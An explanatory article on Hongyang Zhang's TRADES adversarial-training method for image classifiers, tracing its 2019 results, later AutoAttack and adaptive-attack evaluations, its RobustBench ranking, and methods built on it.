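# How Hongyang Zhang's TRADES Held Up Under AutoAttack and RobustBench

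## TRADES and the robustness its authors reported in 2019

TRADES is a method for training image classifiers so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image do not alter their answers. Hongyang Zhang and five co-authors presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The name stands for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". The tradeoff is between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on manipulated ones, and whoever trains the network sets it with a single number. Researchers have since tested such methods with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by the results.

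### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a classifier gets it wrong. In images, people often can't see the change. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to make such inputs with gradients, according to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency.

The limit, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual choice for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or about 0.031, which equals eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file.

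A defended classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within ε. Evaluators cannot try every permitted change to an image, so they measure robust accuracy by running a particular attack. The result is an upper bound, because a stronger attack may lower it.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts near the original image and computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how to change each pixel to make the network's prediction worse. It changes every pixel by a small step in that direction, reduces any total change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats. PGD is a white-box attack because it uses the network's gradients, whereas a black-box attack uses only the network's outputs.

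Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used PGD as part of a defense in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In PGD adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network at every step, then updates its weights on the attacked images with their true labels. Formally, training minimizes the average worst-case loss over the permitted changes to each image.

Without a defense, an ordinary network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under a one-step attack with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy fell as the attack grew stronger, from 56.1% against a one-step attack to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

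### The loss and how training minimizes it

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a piece of bookkeeping. A classifier can fail on an attacked image because it already had the clean image wrong, or because it had the clean image right and some permitted change tips it over. The share of images in the first group is the natural error. The share in the second is the boundary error, since those images lie within ε of the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Hence:

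robust error = natural error + boundary error

Lowering one part can raise the other. In the paper's toy example, the data are points on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips every ε. The most accurate classifier gets every clean point right, but an attacker can always push a point into a neighbouring stretch, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels every point positive is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

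TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training loss:

loss = cross-entropy(f(x), y) + β × max KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's list of class probabilities for the clean image x, y is the true label, and x′ ranges over all images within ε of x. Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the network's probability for the true class. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero only when they match. The second term doesn't use the label. It penalizes differences between the network's outputs for x and x′, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

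The weight β, written 1/λ in the paper, sets the balance between robustness and accuracy. In the code repository, Zhang, Yu and colleagues advise values from 1 to 10 and note that a larger β makes the network more robust but less accurate. In their CIFAR-10 tests on ResNet-18, a smaller network, increasing β from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%.

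Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The network gives the clean image probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), and the worst change found to the image moves them to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The cross-entropy is −ln 0.80, about 0.223. The divergence is 0.80 ln(0.80/0.50) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.40) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10), about 0.194. The loss is about 0.42 at β = 1 and 1.39 at β = 6, where the robustness term makes up more than four-fifths of the total.

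The first class still wins after the attack, so this image would count as robust in a test. TRADES penalizes the lost confidence all the same. PGD adversarial training would do so too, but through a single number, −ln 0.50 or about 0.69, which does not separate a network that was unsure from the start from one that the attack has shaken. (The order of the two predictions in the divergence is a matter of choice. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) has them the other way round, which would give 0.227 here.)

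Finding the worst x′ exactly is out of reach for a deep network, so training approximates it. For CIFAR-10, one round went as follows:

1. Take a batch of 128 training images and make a copy of each, adding random noise on the order of 0.001 per pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence between the predictions for the original and the copy, and move every pixel of the copy by 0.007 in the direction that increases it.
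3. Pull the copy back to within 0.031 of the original, and repeat the last two operations until there have been ten steps.
4. Compute the full loss from the originals and the finished copies, and update the network's weights to reduce it.

The search would fail without the noise in the first step. When the copy equals the original, the two predictions are identical and the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. The gradient there is also zero, so a search that began exactly at the clean image would have no direction to move in. A tiny offset is enough to start the search, and ten steps of 0.007 are more than enough to reach the edge of the permitted range.

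TRADES resembles an earlier method, adversarial logit pairing, which also penalizes differences between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. The resemblance later raised doubts about TRADES. Zhang and colleagues stressed that logit pairing designs its attacks to increase the loss on the true label instead of the divergence between the two outputs, and that it compares outputs by plain distance, which their theory does not cover.

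That theory concerns two-class problems. Because directly minimizing the number of mistakes is intractable, it uses a smooth "surrogate" loss instead. The theorem bounds how far a classifier's robust error can exceed the lowest natural error that any classifier could reach. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first depends on the surrogate loss on clean data, and the second is the average surrogate loss for the worst disagreement between f(x) and f(x′). The bound holds for every data distribution and classifier. A companion theorem shows that no better bound of this kind exists in general, because the two sides are nearly equal for some distribution and classifier.

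Much of this does not carry over to the networks that people train. CIFAR-10 has ten classes rather than two, and the authors describe the multi-class loss as a heuristic extension. They also drop a mathematical transformation that the theorem applies to the clean loss, and let the weight β absorb its effect. Most importantly, the theorem refers to the true worst case within ε, while training searches for it with ten gradient steps. If the search misses it, the computed loss is too low. A low TRADES loss therefore does not certify robustness, and the evidence for the method has to come from testing the trained networks with attacks.

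### The results of 2019

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 and WideResNet-34-10, an image network 34 layers deep and ten times the standard width. Zhang and colleagues attacked their networks with PGD and compared them with the PGD-trained model of Mądry and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | not reported |
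| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 48.90% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 56.43% |

At β = 1, TRADES slightly outperformed PGD adversarial training on both clean and robust accuracy. At β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower and its robust accuracy 9.6 points higher. In terms of the split above, natural error rose from 12.7% to 15.1% while the measured boundary error fell from about 40% to 28%, which is the trade-off the loss was meant to produce. Zhang's team also trained its own PGD network, which reached 47.66% robust accuracy, so the gap does not come from comparing TRADES with an unusually weak PGD model.

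On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, TRADES had 96.07% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, almost the same as the 96.01% for PGD adversarial training. Under 1,000 steps, TRADES had 95.60% accuracy.

Increasing PGD from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the β = 6 network's accuracy by only 0.18 points, which suggests that running it longer would make little further difference. But the extra steps follow the same gradients of the same loss, and a different kind of attack might succeed where PGD stalls. The paper's other attacks were all weaker than PGD, so they could not rule this out. One left the network with 81.58% accuracy, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

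TRADES had also won a contest in which other people supplied the attacks. The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference, tested submitted classifiers against submitted attacks on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Under the rules described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), an attack could query a classifier at most 1,000 times per image, and each query returned only the label the classifier chose. For each image, the organizers recorded the smallest change that any of the five best attacks needed to fool the classifier, and the classifier's score was the median over all test images. The final round used 500 images that the organizers had kept secret. The TRADES entry came first among 1,995 submissions to the track for robust models. The TRADES paper, which used the mean size of the change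 instead of the median, reports that the entry beat the runner-up by 11.41%.

The contest was a real outside test of TRADES, but not of the CIFAR-10 model. The winning entry combined three other networks trained with TRADES. The contest measured the total size of a change across the whole image, with no cap on each pixel, and attackers could not see gradients. When Brendel and colleagues later attacked the three winning defenses with full access, the improvement over the baseline models carried over only "to a small extent". The win is good evidence that TRADES helps against attackers with little information, but weak evidence that the 56% on CIFAR-10 would hold up against a determined white-box attack.

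### Why the figures needed outside testing

Several defenses published shortly before TRADES had looked strong only in their original tests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on gradient masking, which makes a network look more robust than it is because its gradients are not useful to attacks. Some, for example, passed the image through an operation with no usable gradient, so PGD could not find the adversarial examples that still existed. Attacks that worked around the masking, in this case by substituting a smooth approximation when computing gradients, broke six of the seven completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10, the masked defenses kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under attack, compared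 with 47% for PGD adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking.

TRADES has none of the features that caused the trouble in those seven defenses. It produces an ordinary network, with no added randomness and no step that blocks gradients. The 2019 results also lack two of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, and black-box attacks that beat white-box ones. The β = 1 network kept 56.38% accuracy against a one-step attack and 49.14% against a twenty-step attack. It kept 70.14% against adversarial examples made with the gradients of a different, PGD-trained network instead of its own.

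These checks make crude masking unlikely. They cannot exclude a milder form, because a network can learn misleading gradients during training even if nobody designed them in. Overestimated robustness later became a concern for TRADES itself, as the title of *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) indicates.

Because one working attack is enough to break a defense, its builders have to show that none exists, and they are poorly placed to think of an attack they overlooked. Zhang and colleagues published their trained CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks and invited others to attack them.

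## Attacks on the released TRADES model from 2019 on

Zhang and colleagues ran the challenge through their code repository. Entrants downloaded the trained β = 6 model and the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, changed each image by up to 0.031 per pixel, and ran a script that counted how many the model still classified correctly. Everyone attacked the same model on the same images, so the entries are comparable down to a single image, or 0.01 percentage points.

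| Date | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 paper | PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% |
| June 2019 | FAB | 53.44% |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted | 53.07% |
| February 2020 | ODI-PGD | 53.01% |
| September 2020 | EWR-PGD | 52.95% |
| 14 December 2020 | CAA | 52.94% |
| 20 December 2020 | EWR-PGD, second entry | 52.92% |

Most of the drop came from a single entry, Francesco Croce's FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) attack, which fooled the network on 299 more images than PGD had. Entries over the next year and a half added another 52 images.

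FAB looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the image, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. MultiTargeted runs PGD once for each wrong class, pushing the image towards that class, and keeps any result that fools the network. ODI-PGD picks a random direction in the space of class scores, shifts the image so that the scores move that way, and starts PGD from there. CAA (Composite Adversarial Attack) chains several attacks, each starting from the previous one's output.

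The flattening suggests that the true figure is not far below 52.92%, but these attacks could share a weakness because they all follow gradients of the same class scores.

### How AutoAttack works

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no tuning and that anyone could run on a new defense. They blamed many inflated results on the loss function and fixed step size of ordinary PGD.

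The researchers tried PGD with seven step sizes on the PGD-trained and TRADES networks. At every step size, it tended to stall at a lower loss than their own method reached. This helps explain why 1,000 steps of PGD had reduced the TRADES network's accuracy little more than 20 steps had.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it goes:

1. It begins with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move.
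2. It reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. At a checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it left it unchanged last time and has found no better point since.
4. After halving, it returns to the best point so far and continues from there.

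The other problem is cross-entropy. A network turns its raw class scores, called logits, into probabilities, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the image is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i

where z are the logits, p the probabilities, y the true class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, p_y is close to 1, every other p_i is close to 0, and the whole expression shrinks towards zero.

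If the logits are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, p_y is about 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the network's answer on any image, but it reduces the second class's probability to about e^−200, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. Croce and Hein found a real case in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient was zero at almost every pixel. Dividing the network's logits by a constant made PGD work much better.

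Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class at 5, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/400, which is also −0.5 because the scale cancels. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and is positive when another class has the largest logit.

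AutoAttack combines four attacks. The first two use Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a version of DLR that targets nine wrong classes in turn, which covers all of them on CIFAR-10. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, and it works on some networks with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries per image.

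An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein found networks on which one attack failed badly while another worked. Even attacks with similar success rates often fool the network on different images, so together they fool it on more images than any one does alone.

### The result for TRADES

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks that had no random components. For all but one, they measured a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks and 3.35 points for TRADES.

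Their separate runs show which changes lowered the accuracy. With the same cross-entropy loss, 100 steps of Auto-PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 55.28%, lower than 1,000 steps of ordinary PGD had. Changing the loss to DLR, with five restarts, gave 54.04%. Targeting each wrong class in turn gave 53.10%, and the other three attacks together fooled the network on only two more images. The 2019 figure was too high because of general shortcomings in PGD, and correcting it did not require an attack designed for TRADES.

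For comparison, Wang and Zhang (a different Zhang) reported 66.9% in 2019 for a defense with higher clean accuracy than TRADES. Another defense, k-Winners Take All, by Xiao and colleagues, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the predictions jump when the input changes even slightly.

| Network (CIFAR-10) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Reported |
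|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| PGD adversarial training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| k-Winners Take All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

k-Winners Take All shows one of the warning signs of gradient masking, a black-box attack that beats the white-box ones: Square Attack left 20.44% and the best gradient attack 32.34%. On TRADES, Square Attack was more than six points weaker than the best gradient attack, which is the normal pattern when gradients are informative. This is a better check than the black-box test in the 2019 paper, which reused adversarial examples made for a different network. Reused examples are often weak even when nothing is masked.

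Square Attack would not have exposed Wang and Zhang's network, though. The sign of masking there is the 40-point gap between the cross-entropy and DLR results, which shows that the network had become hard to attack through one particular loss. For TRADES the gap is 2.2 points. Together, the Square Attack result and the small gap are strong evidence that the released CIFAR-10 model does not owe its score to gradient masking. This evidence applies only to that model, since *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* found masking in some networks that others trained with the same loss.

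TRADES also kept its lead over PGD adversarial training, by 9.04 points under AutoAttack compared with 9.39 in the reported figures. Croce and Hein tested the PGD network at a limit of 8/255, very slightly more than the 0.031 for TRADES, but that difference is too small to explain a nine-point lead. Of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at about this limit, only four scored higher than TRADES, and three of those used extra data or pretraining.

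On MNIST, TRADES's robust accuracy fell from 95.60% to 92.83%. Square Attack was the strongest single attack, leaving 92.97%, compared with 93.58% for the best gradient attack. This pattern, which can suggest masking for the reasons above, seems to come from MNIST and its large limit of 0.3 rather than from TRADES in particular. The gap is small, and Square Attack was the best or joint-best single attack on all nine MNIST networks in the study, including one with a mathematical proof of most of its robustness.

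The PGD-trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues scored 88.50%, 4.3 points below TRADES. The two methods had appeared about equal on MNIST in the 2019 paper, though that comparison may have used a different PGD network. Later entries in the open challenge lowered the TRADES figure slightly further, to 92.46% in August 2021, the latest date on either of the challenge's lists.

### Attacks designed for one defense

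A fixed set of attacks will miss any weakness that none of them exploits. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) therefore designed a separate attack for each of thirteen published defenses. They circumvented all thirteen, even though almost all of the original papers had already included adaptive attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked k-Winners Take All. They averaged its gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, which smoothed out the jumps, and cut the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. AutoAttack had left 18.50% on the version that Croce and Hein tested. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool, however sophisticated, can evaluate defenses comprehensively.

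TRADES was not among the thirteen defenses, and the paper neither uses it as a baseline nor cites it. The study therefore does not test TRADES directly, but the way those defenses failed helps in judging it.

Many defenses add a component at inference, such as a detector, a vote among several networks, or a step that deletes random pixels. An attack that mishandles this component can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. TRADES changes only the training, so a gradient computed through the network passes through the entire defense.

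An ordinary gradient attack can overstate a model's robustness if it stops too early. Ensemble Diversity, another of the thirteen defenses, also changes only the training objective, in its case for a group of networks. The Ensemble Diversity paper reported 48.4% accuracy at ε = 0.01 after ten-step attacks, which stopped long before they converged. Tripling the step size reduced that to 26%, and running 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of attack reduced it to 0%. Attacks with far more steps and better step-size schedules than those ten-step attacks have lowered TRADES's accuracy by about three points.

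Tramèr and colleagues also recommend being suspicious of any defense that changes the training loss, because cross-entropy may then be the wrong loss for the attacker. One such defense's accuracy fell below 0.5% once they attacked the quantity the network uses to choose a class. For TRADES, AutoAttack and MultiTargeted already use the obvious alternatives to cross-entropy.

Asymmetrical adversarial training, perhaps the most instructive case, uses one adversarially trained detector per class. Tramèr and colleagues thought its developers had "done everything right" and at first expected the defense to survive. A multi-targeted attack cut one version's robust accuracy from 55% to 37%, below that of PGD adversarial training. Sven Gowal's October 2019 challenge entry used the same type of attack and left TRADES at 53.07%.

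### Stronger attacks after AutoAttack

Later work has mostly made attacks faster, or better at finding the last few vulnerable images. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recorded which of ODI-PGD's random starting directions led to adversarial examples on eleven defended networks, including TRADES, and found that each network had its own bias. Their attack estimates this bias in a first run and uses it to choose later starting points. It also stops attacking images whose loss stays low, which leaves more iterations for promising ones. They report lower robust accuracy than existing methods on each of nearly 50 networks, with about a tenth of the iterations.

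Other attacks target more specific failures. The margin loss, a common alternative to cross-entropy, is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. If the gradient of one term is much larger than that of the other, an attack may effectively optimize only that term. The Margin Decomposition attack in *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) first attacks the two terms alternately and then the full loss. A large difference between its result and PGD's would indicate that a defense has this problem, though not every defense does. LAFEAT, by Yu and colleagues, uses the features in a network's intermediate layers, but it requires training new modules for each network it attacks.

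Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automatically built a combination of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack fooled the most additional images per step. They did not test the released TRADES model, but on 20 other CIFAR-10 networks their combination lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.46 points more than AutoAttack did. The best challenge entry against TRADES is within that range, at 0.16 points below AutoAttack.

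In the same paper, Liu, Peng and Tang also built a combination of attacks specifically against the top-ranked network of the time. They reported 46.3% robust accuracy under this combination, compared with 66.53% under their general-purpose one. The 20-point difference is hard to explain, because three of the four attacks in the tailored combination have close counterparts in AutoAttack and none ran for more than 250 steps. The result needs replication before it counts as evidence that adversarially trained networks in general are much weaker than they look.

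### Tested and certified robustness

A robust accuracy of 52.92% means that the TRADES network is wrong on 4,708 of the 10,000 test images, including 1,508 that it misclassifies without any attack. Nobody in the challenge found changes that cause errors on the other 5,292, but such changes may still exist. Tramèr and colleagues made the same point about one of their own evaluations, where the evidence of robustness was only empirical because there was no certificate.

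A certificate is a proof that no change within the limit can alter the network's answer for a given image. The share of images with a correct, certified answer is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, 93.32% of images have a correct, certified answer and 93.96% are still classified correctly under AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures. The challenge results for TRADES give only an upper bound.

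Zhang and colleagues obtained certified results by combining TRADES with random smoothing. A smoothed classifier classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common class. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no sufficiently small change to the image can alter the result. For changes of up to 2/255, the combination had a certified accuracy of 62.6% and a clean accuracy of 78.7%. The runner-up in their comparison, by Salman and colleagues, had 60.8% and 82.1%.

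The 62.6% comes from a different classifier and a limit only about a quarter as large, so it does not show that smoothing beats the released model's 52.92%. The usual smoothing theorem bounds the total length of a change across the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 components, so changing each by 2/255 gives a length of 2/255 × √3072, or about 0.43. At 8/255 the length is 1.74, so the guarantee would have to cover changes four times as long. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defenses were not yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large limits.

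## RobustBench and the methods built on TRADES, 2020 to 2026

A robust accuracy of 53% is hard to judge without figures for other networks under the same attacks. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the *RobustBench* leaderboard to provide them. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the developers' results, and they use a fixed perturbation limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

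### What the leaderboard admits and how it scores

Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench classifiers that have zero gradients almost everywhere, make random choices, or solve an optimization problem for each image. These features often mask gradients, and TRADES has none of them. Developers of a new entry must also publish a paper and share the trained network. If they supply only their own AutoAttack result, the organizers mark the entry as unverified and may later remove it.

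AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a network that meets these conditions. It therefore issues a warning when Square Attack, its black-box component, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient attacks. This rule was based on k-Winners Take All, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack. The leaderboard lists the TRADES model's warning status as unknown, but Croce and Hein's separate runs show that Square Attack can have fooled the model on at most two images, or 0.02 points, that the gradient attacks missed.

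The leaderboard shows each network's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any evaluation has found, and ranks the networks by the second figure. The two figures can differ greatly when developers add components to a network after training. MeanSparse, from 2024, replaces feature values close to their average with the average itself, which removes small variations but also blocks gradients. Evaluators got around this with the kind of gradient approximation Athalye and colleagues used in 2018.

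| Added component | Dataset and network | Without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10, modified WideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

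CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. A neural ODE block processes features by solving a differential equation. In all four cases, the component seemed to help under AutoAttack, but the gain disappeared under an attack that accounted for it. Without these extra evaluations, a MeanSparse network would hold first place on CIFAR-10.

### Where the released TRADES model stands

In April 2026, RobustBench ranked the released TRADES model 67th of 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks, with 53.08% robust accuracy. The organizers tested it at its own perturbation limit of 0.031, which is slightly easier than 8/255. The column for the lowest known accuracy also shows 53.08%, omitting the 52.92% from the open challenge. Correcting it would not change the model's rank, because the next network has 52.86%.

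Many of the networks ranked above TRADES are larger or were trained on more images. Nine of them use the same architecture, WideResNet-34-10, and no images beyond the CIFAR-10 training set. The best of these, from 2022, has 58.04% robust accuracy, so changes to the training procedure alone have added about five points. The top entry is 20.6 points above TRADES.

The TRADES figure is probably more reliable than most of those ranked above it. Croce and colleagues noted that researchers test new attacks on the released TRADES and PGD-trained models so often that some attacks may be overfitted to them. Models that fewer people have attacked are more likely to lose another percentage point of robust accuracy.

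*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness, found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Research has continued elsewhere. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from training classifiers to match the internal representations of image generators, but the April list had no entry from that work.

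### Methods that extend TRADES

The robustness term in the TRADES loss does not depend on the true label, so it can use unlabelled images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used this idea in robust self-training, which they introduced in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 photographs from a larger collection, and then trained a new network on both sets with the TRADES loss. If the first classifier labels a photograph wrongly, the error affects only the cross-entropy term.

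Their WideResNet-28-10 has 59.53% robust accuracy and 89.69% clean accuracy on the leaderboard, 6.5 and 4.8 points above the released TRADES model, which uses a slightly larger network. Both accuracies rose, so part of the trade-off seen in 2019 came from having only 50,000 training images.

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, changes the loss. Yisen Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020):

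loss = −ln p_y(x′) − ln(1 − max p_k(x′)) + λ × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) × (1 − p_y(x))

Here p_y is the probability of the true class, the maximum runs over the wrong classes k, and λ is a weight like β. The first two terms train the network on the attacked image, whereas TRADES applies cross-entropy to the clean one. The last factor gives more weight to images that the network gets wrong. For example, the divergence is multiplied by 0.20 if the network gives the true class a probability of 0.80 on the clean image, and by 0.90 if that probability is 0.10.

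The MART paper reported higher accuracy than TRADES under PGD. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, later trained the same networks with each loss and tested them with AutoAttack as well:

| Network and loss (CIFAR-10) | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD adversarial training | 85.44% | 53.13% | 48.45% |
| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 83.86% | 55.69% | 51.79% |
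| WideResNet-28-10, MART | 82.83% | 57.00% | 50.30% |
| ResNet-50, PGD adversarial training | 84.05% | 54.37% | 49.97% |
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 82.26% | 54.50% | 49.91% |
| ResNet-50, MART | 77.98% | 52.70% | 47.17% |

On the WideResNet, MART beats TRADES by 1.3 points under PGD but loses by 1.5 under AutoAttack. Much of its reported advantage seems to come from being harder to attack with ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-100, MART is about 0.3 points ahead of TRADES under AutoAttack for both networks, too small a difference to mean much. The ResNet-50 rows show that TRADES does not always beat PGD adversarial training.

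Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), by Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), can be added to TRADES or to another loss. It addresses the problem that adversarially trained networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. Training solves:

min over w, max over v of the average adversarial loss at weights w + v, where ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖ for every layer l

Here w is the network's weights, v is a change to them, and γ limits that change to about 1% of each layer's size or less. The adversarial loss can be the TRADES loss. Each training step works as follows:

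1. Find the attacked images x′ for the current weights, as usual.
2. Move the weights a small distance in the direction that raises the loss on those images.
3. Compute the gradient at the moved weights, undo the move, and update the original weights with that gradient.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) trains a network whose loss stays low when its weights change slightly, which tends to go with better performance on new images. Combined with TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, AWP has 56.17% robust accuracy and 85.36% clean accuracy, compared with 53.08% and 84.92% for the released TRADES model. With extra unlabelled images and WideResNet-28-10, its robust accuracy is 60.04%, only half a point above robust self-training. A small gain is to be expected there, because AWP works against overfitting and the extra data already reduces it.

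Cui and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* that, for training purposes, the divergence is equivalent to the sum of two simpler losses: a weighted squared difference between the logits for the clean and attacked images, and a cross-entropy that uses one output as the target for the other. They then changed the squared term to adjust both outputs instead of one, and based its weights on class averages to reduce the influence of unusual images.

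With WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million generated images, their network has 67.73% robust accuracy, compared with 67.31% for the best network of that size trained with the ordinary TRADES loss and the same number of images. The 0.42-point gain is small but probably more than chance, because five repeated runs of a similar TRADES recipe had a standard deviation of 0.12 points.

### Training on generated images

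In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues added training images without collecting new photographs. They generated a million images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, and trained on seven generated images for every three originals. The diffusion model had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set. All their experiments used the TRADES loss.

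More images help because adversarial training overfits. After a certain point, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. In a later experiment from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023), robust accuracy without generated images peaked at 54.37% and fell to 45.29% by the end of training. With a million generated images, it did not decline and ended at 63.50%.

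The images have to be varied. The diffusion model added 6.3 points, while two other kinds of generator that Rebuffi and colleagues tried added 1.1 and 1.6. For the weaker of these two, 88% of generated images resembled another generated image more than any real one, compared with 58% for the diffusion model.

Gowal and colleagues extended this work in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), using up to 100 million images. Wang and colleagues switched to a newer diffusion model and trained with TRADES at β = 5. The table compares the results on one architecture, WideResNet-28-10. An epoch is 50,000 training images, whatever mixture they come from.

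| Work | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuffi and colleagues | none | 400 | 84.32% | 54.44% |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | 1 million | 800 | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 100 million | 2,000 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 million, newer generator | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 million, newer generator | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |

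The two runs with a million images used the same number of epochs and batch size, so most of the 3.2-point difference between them probably comes from the better generator. A million of its images helped slightly more than 100 million from the older one.

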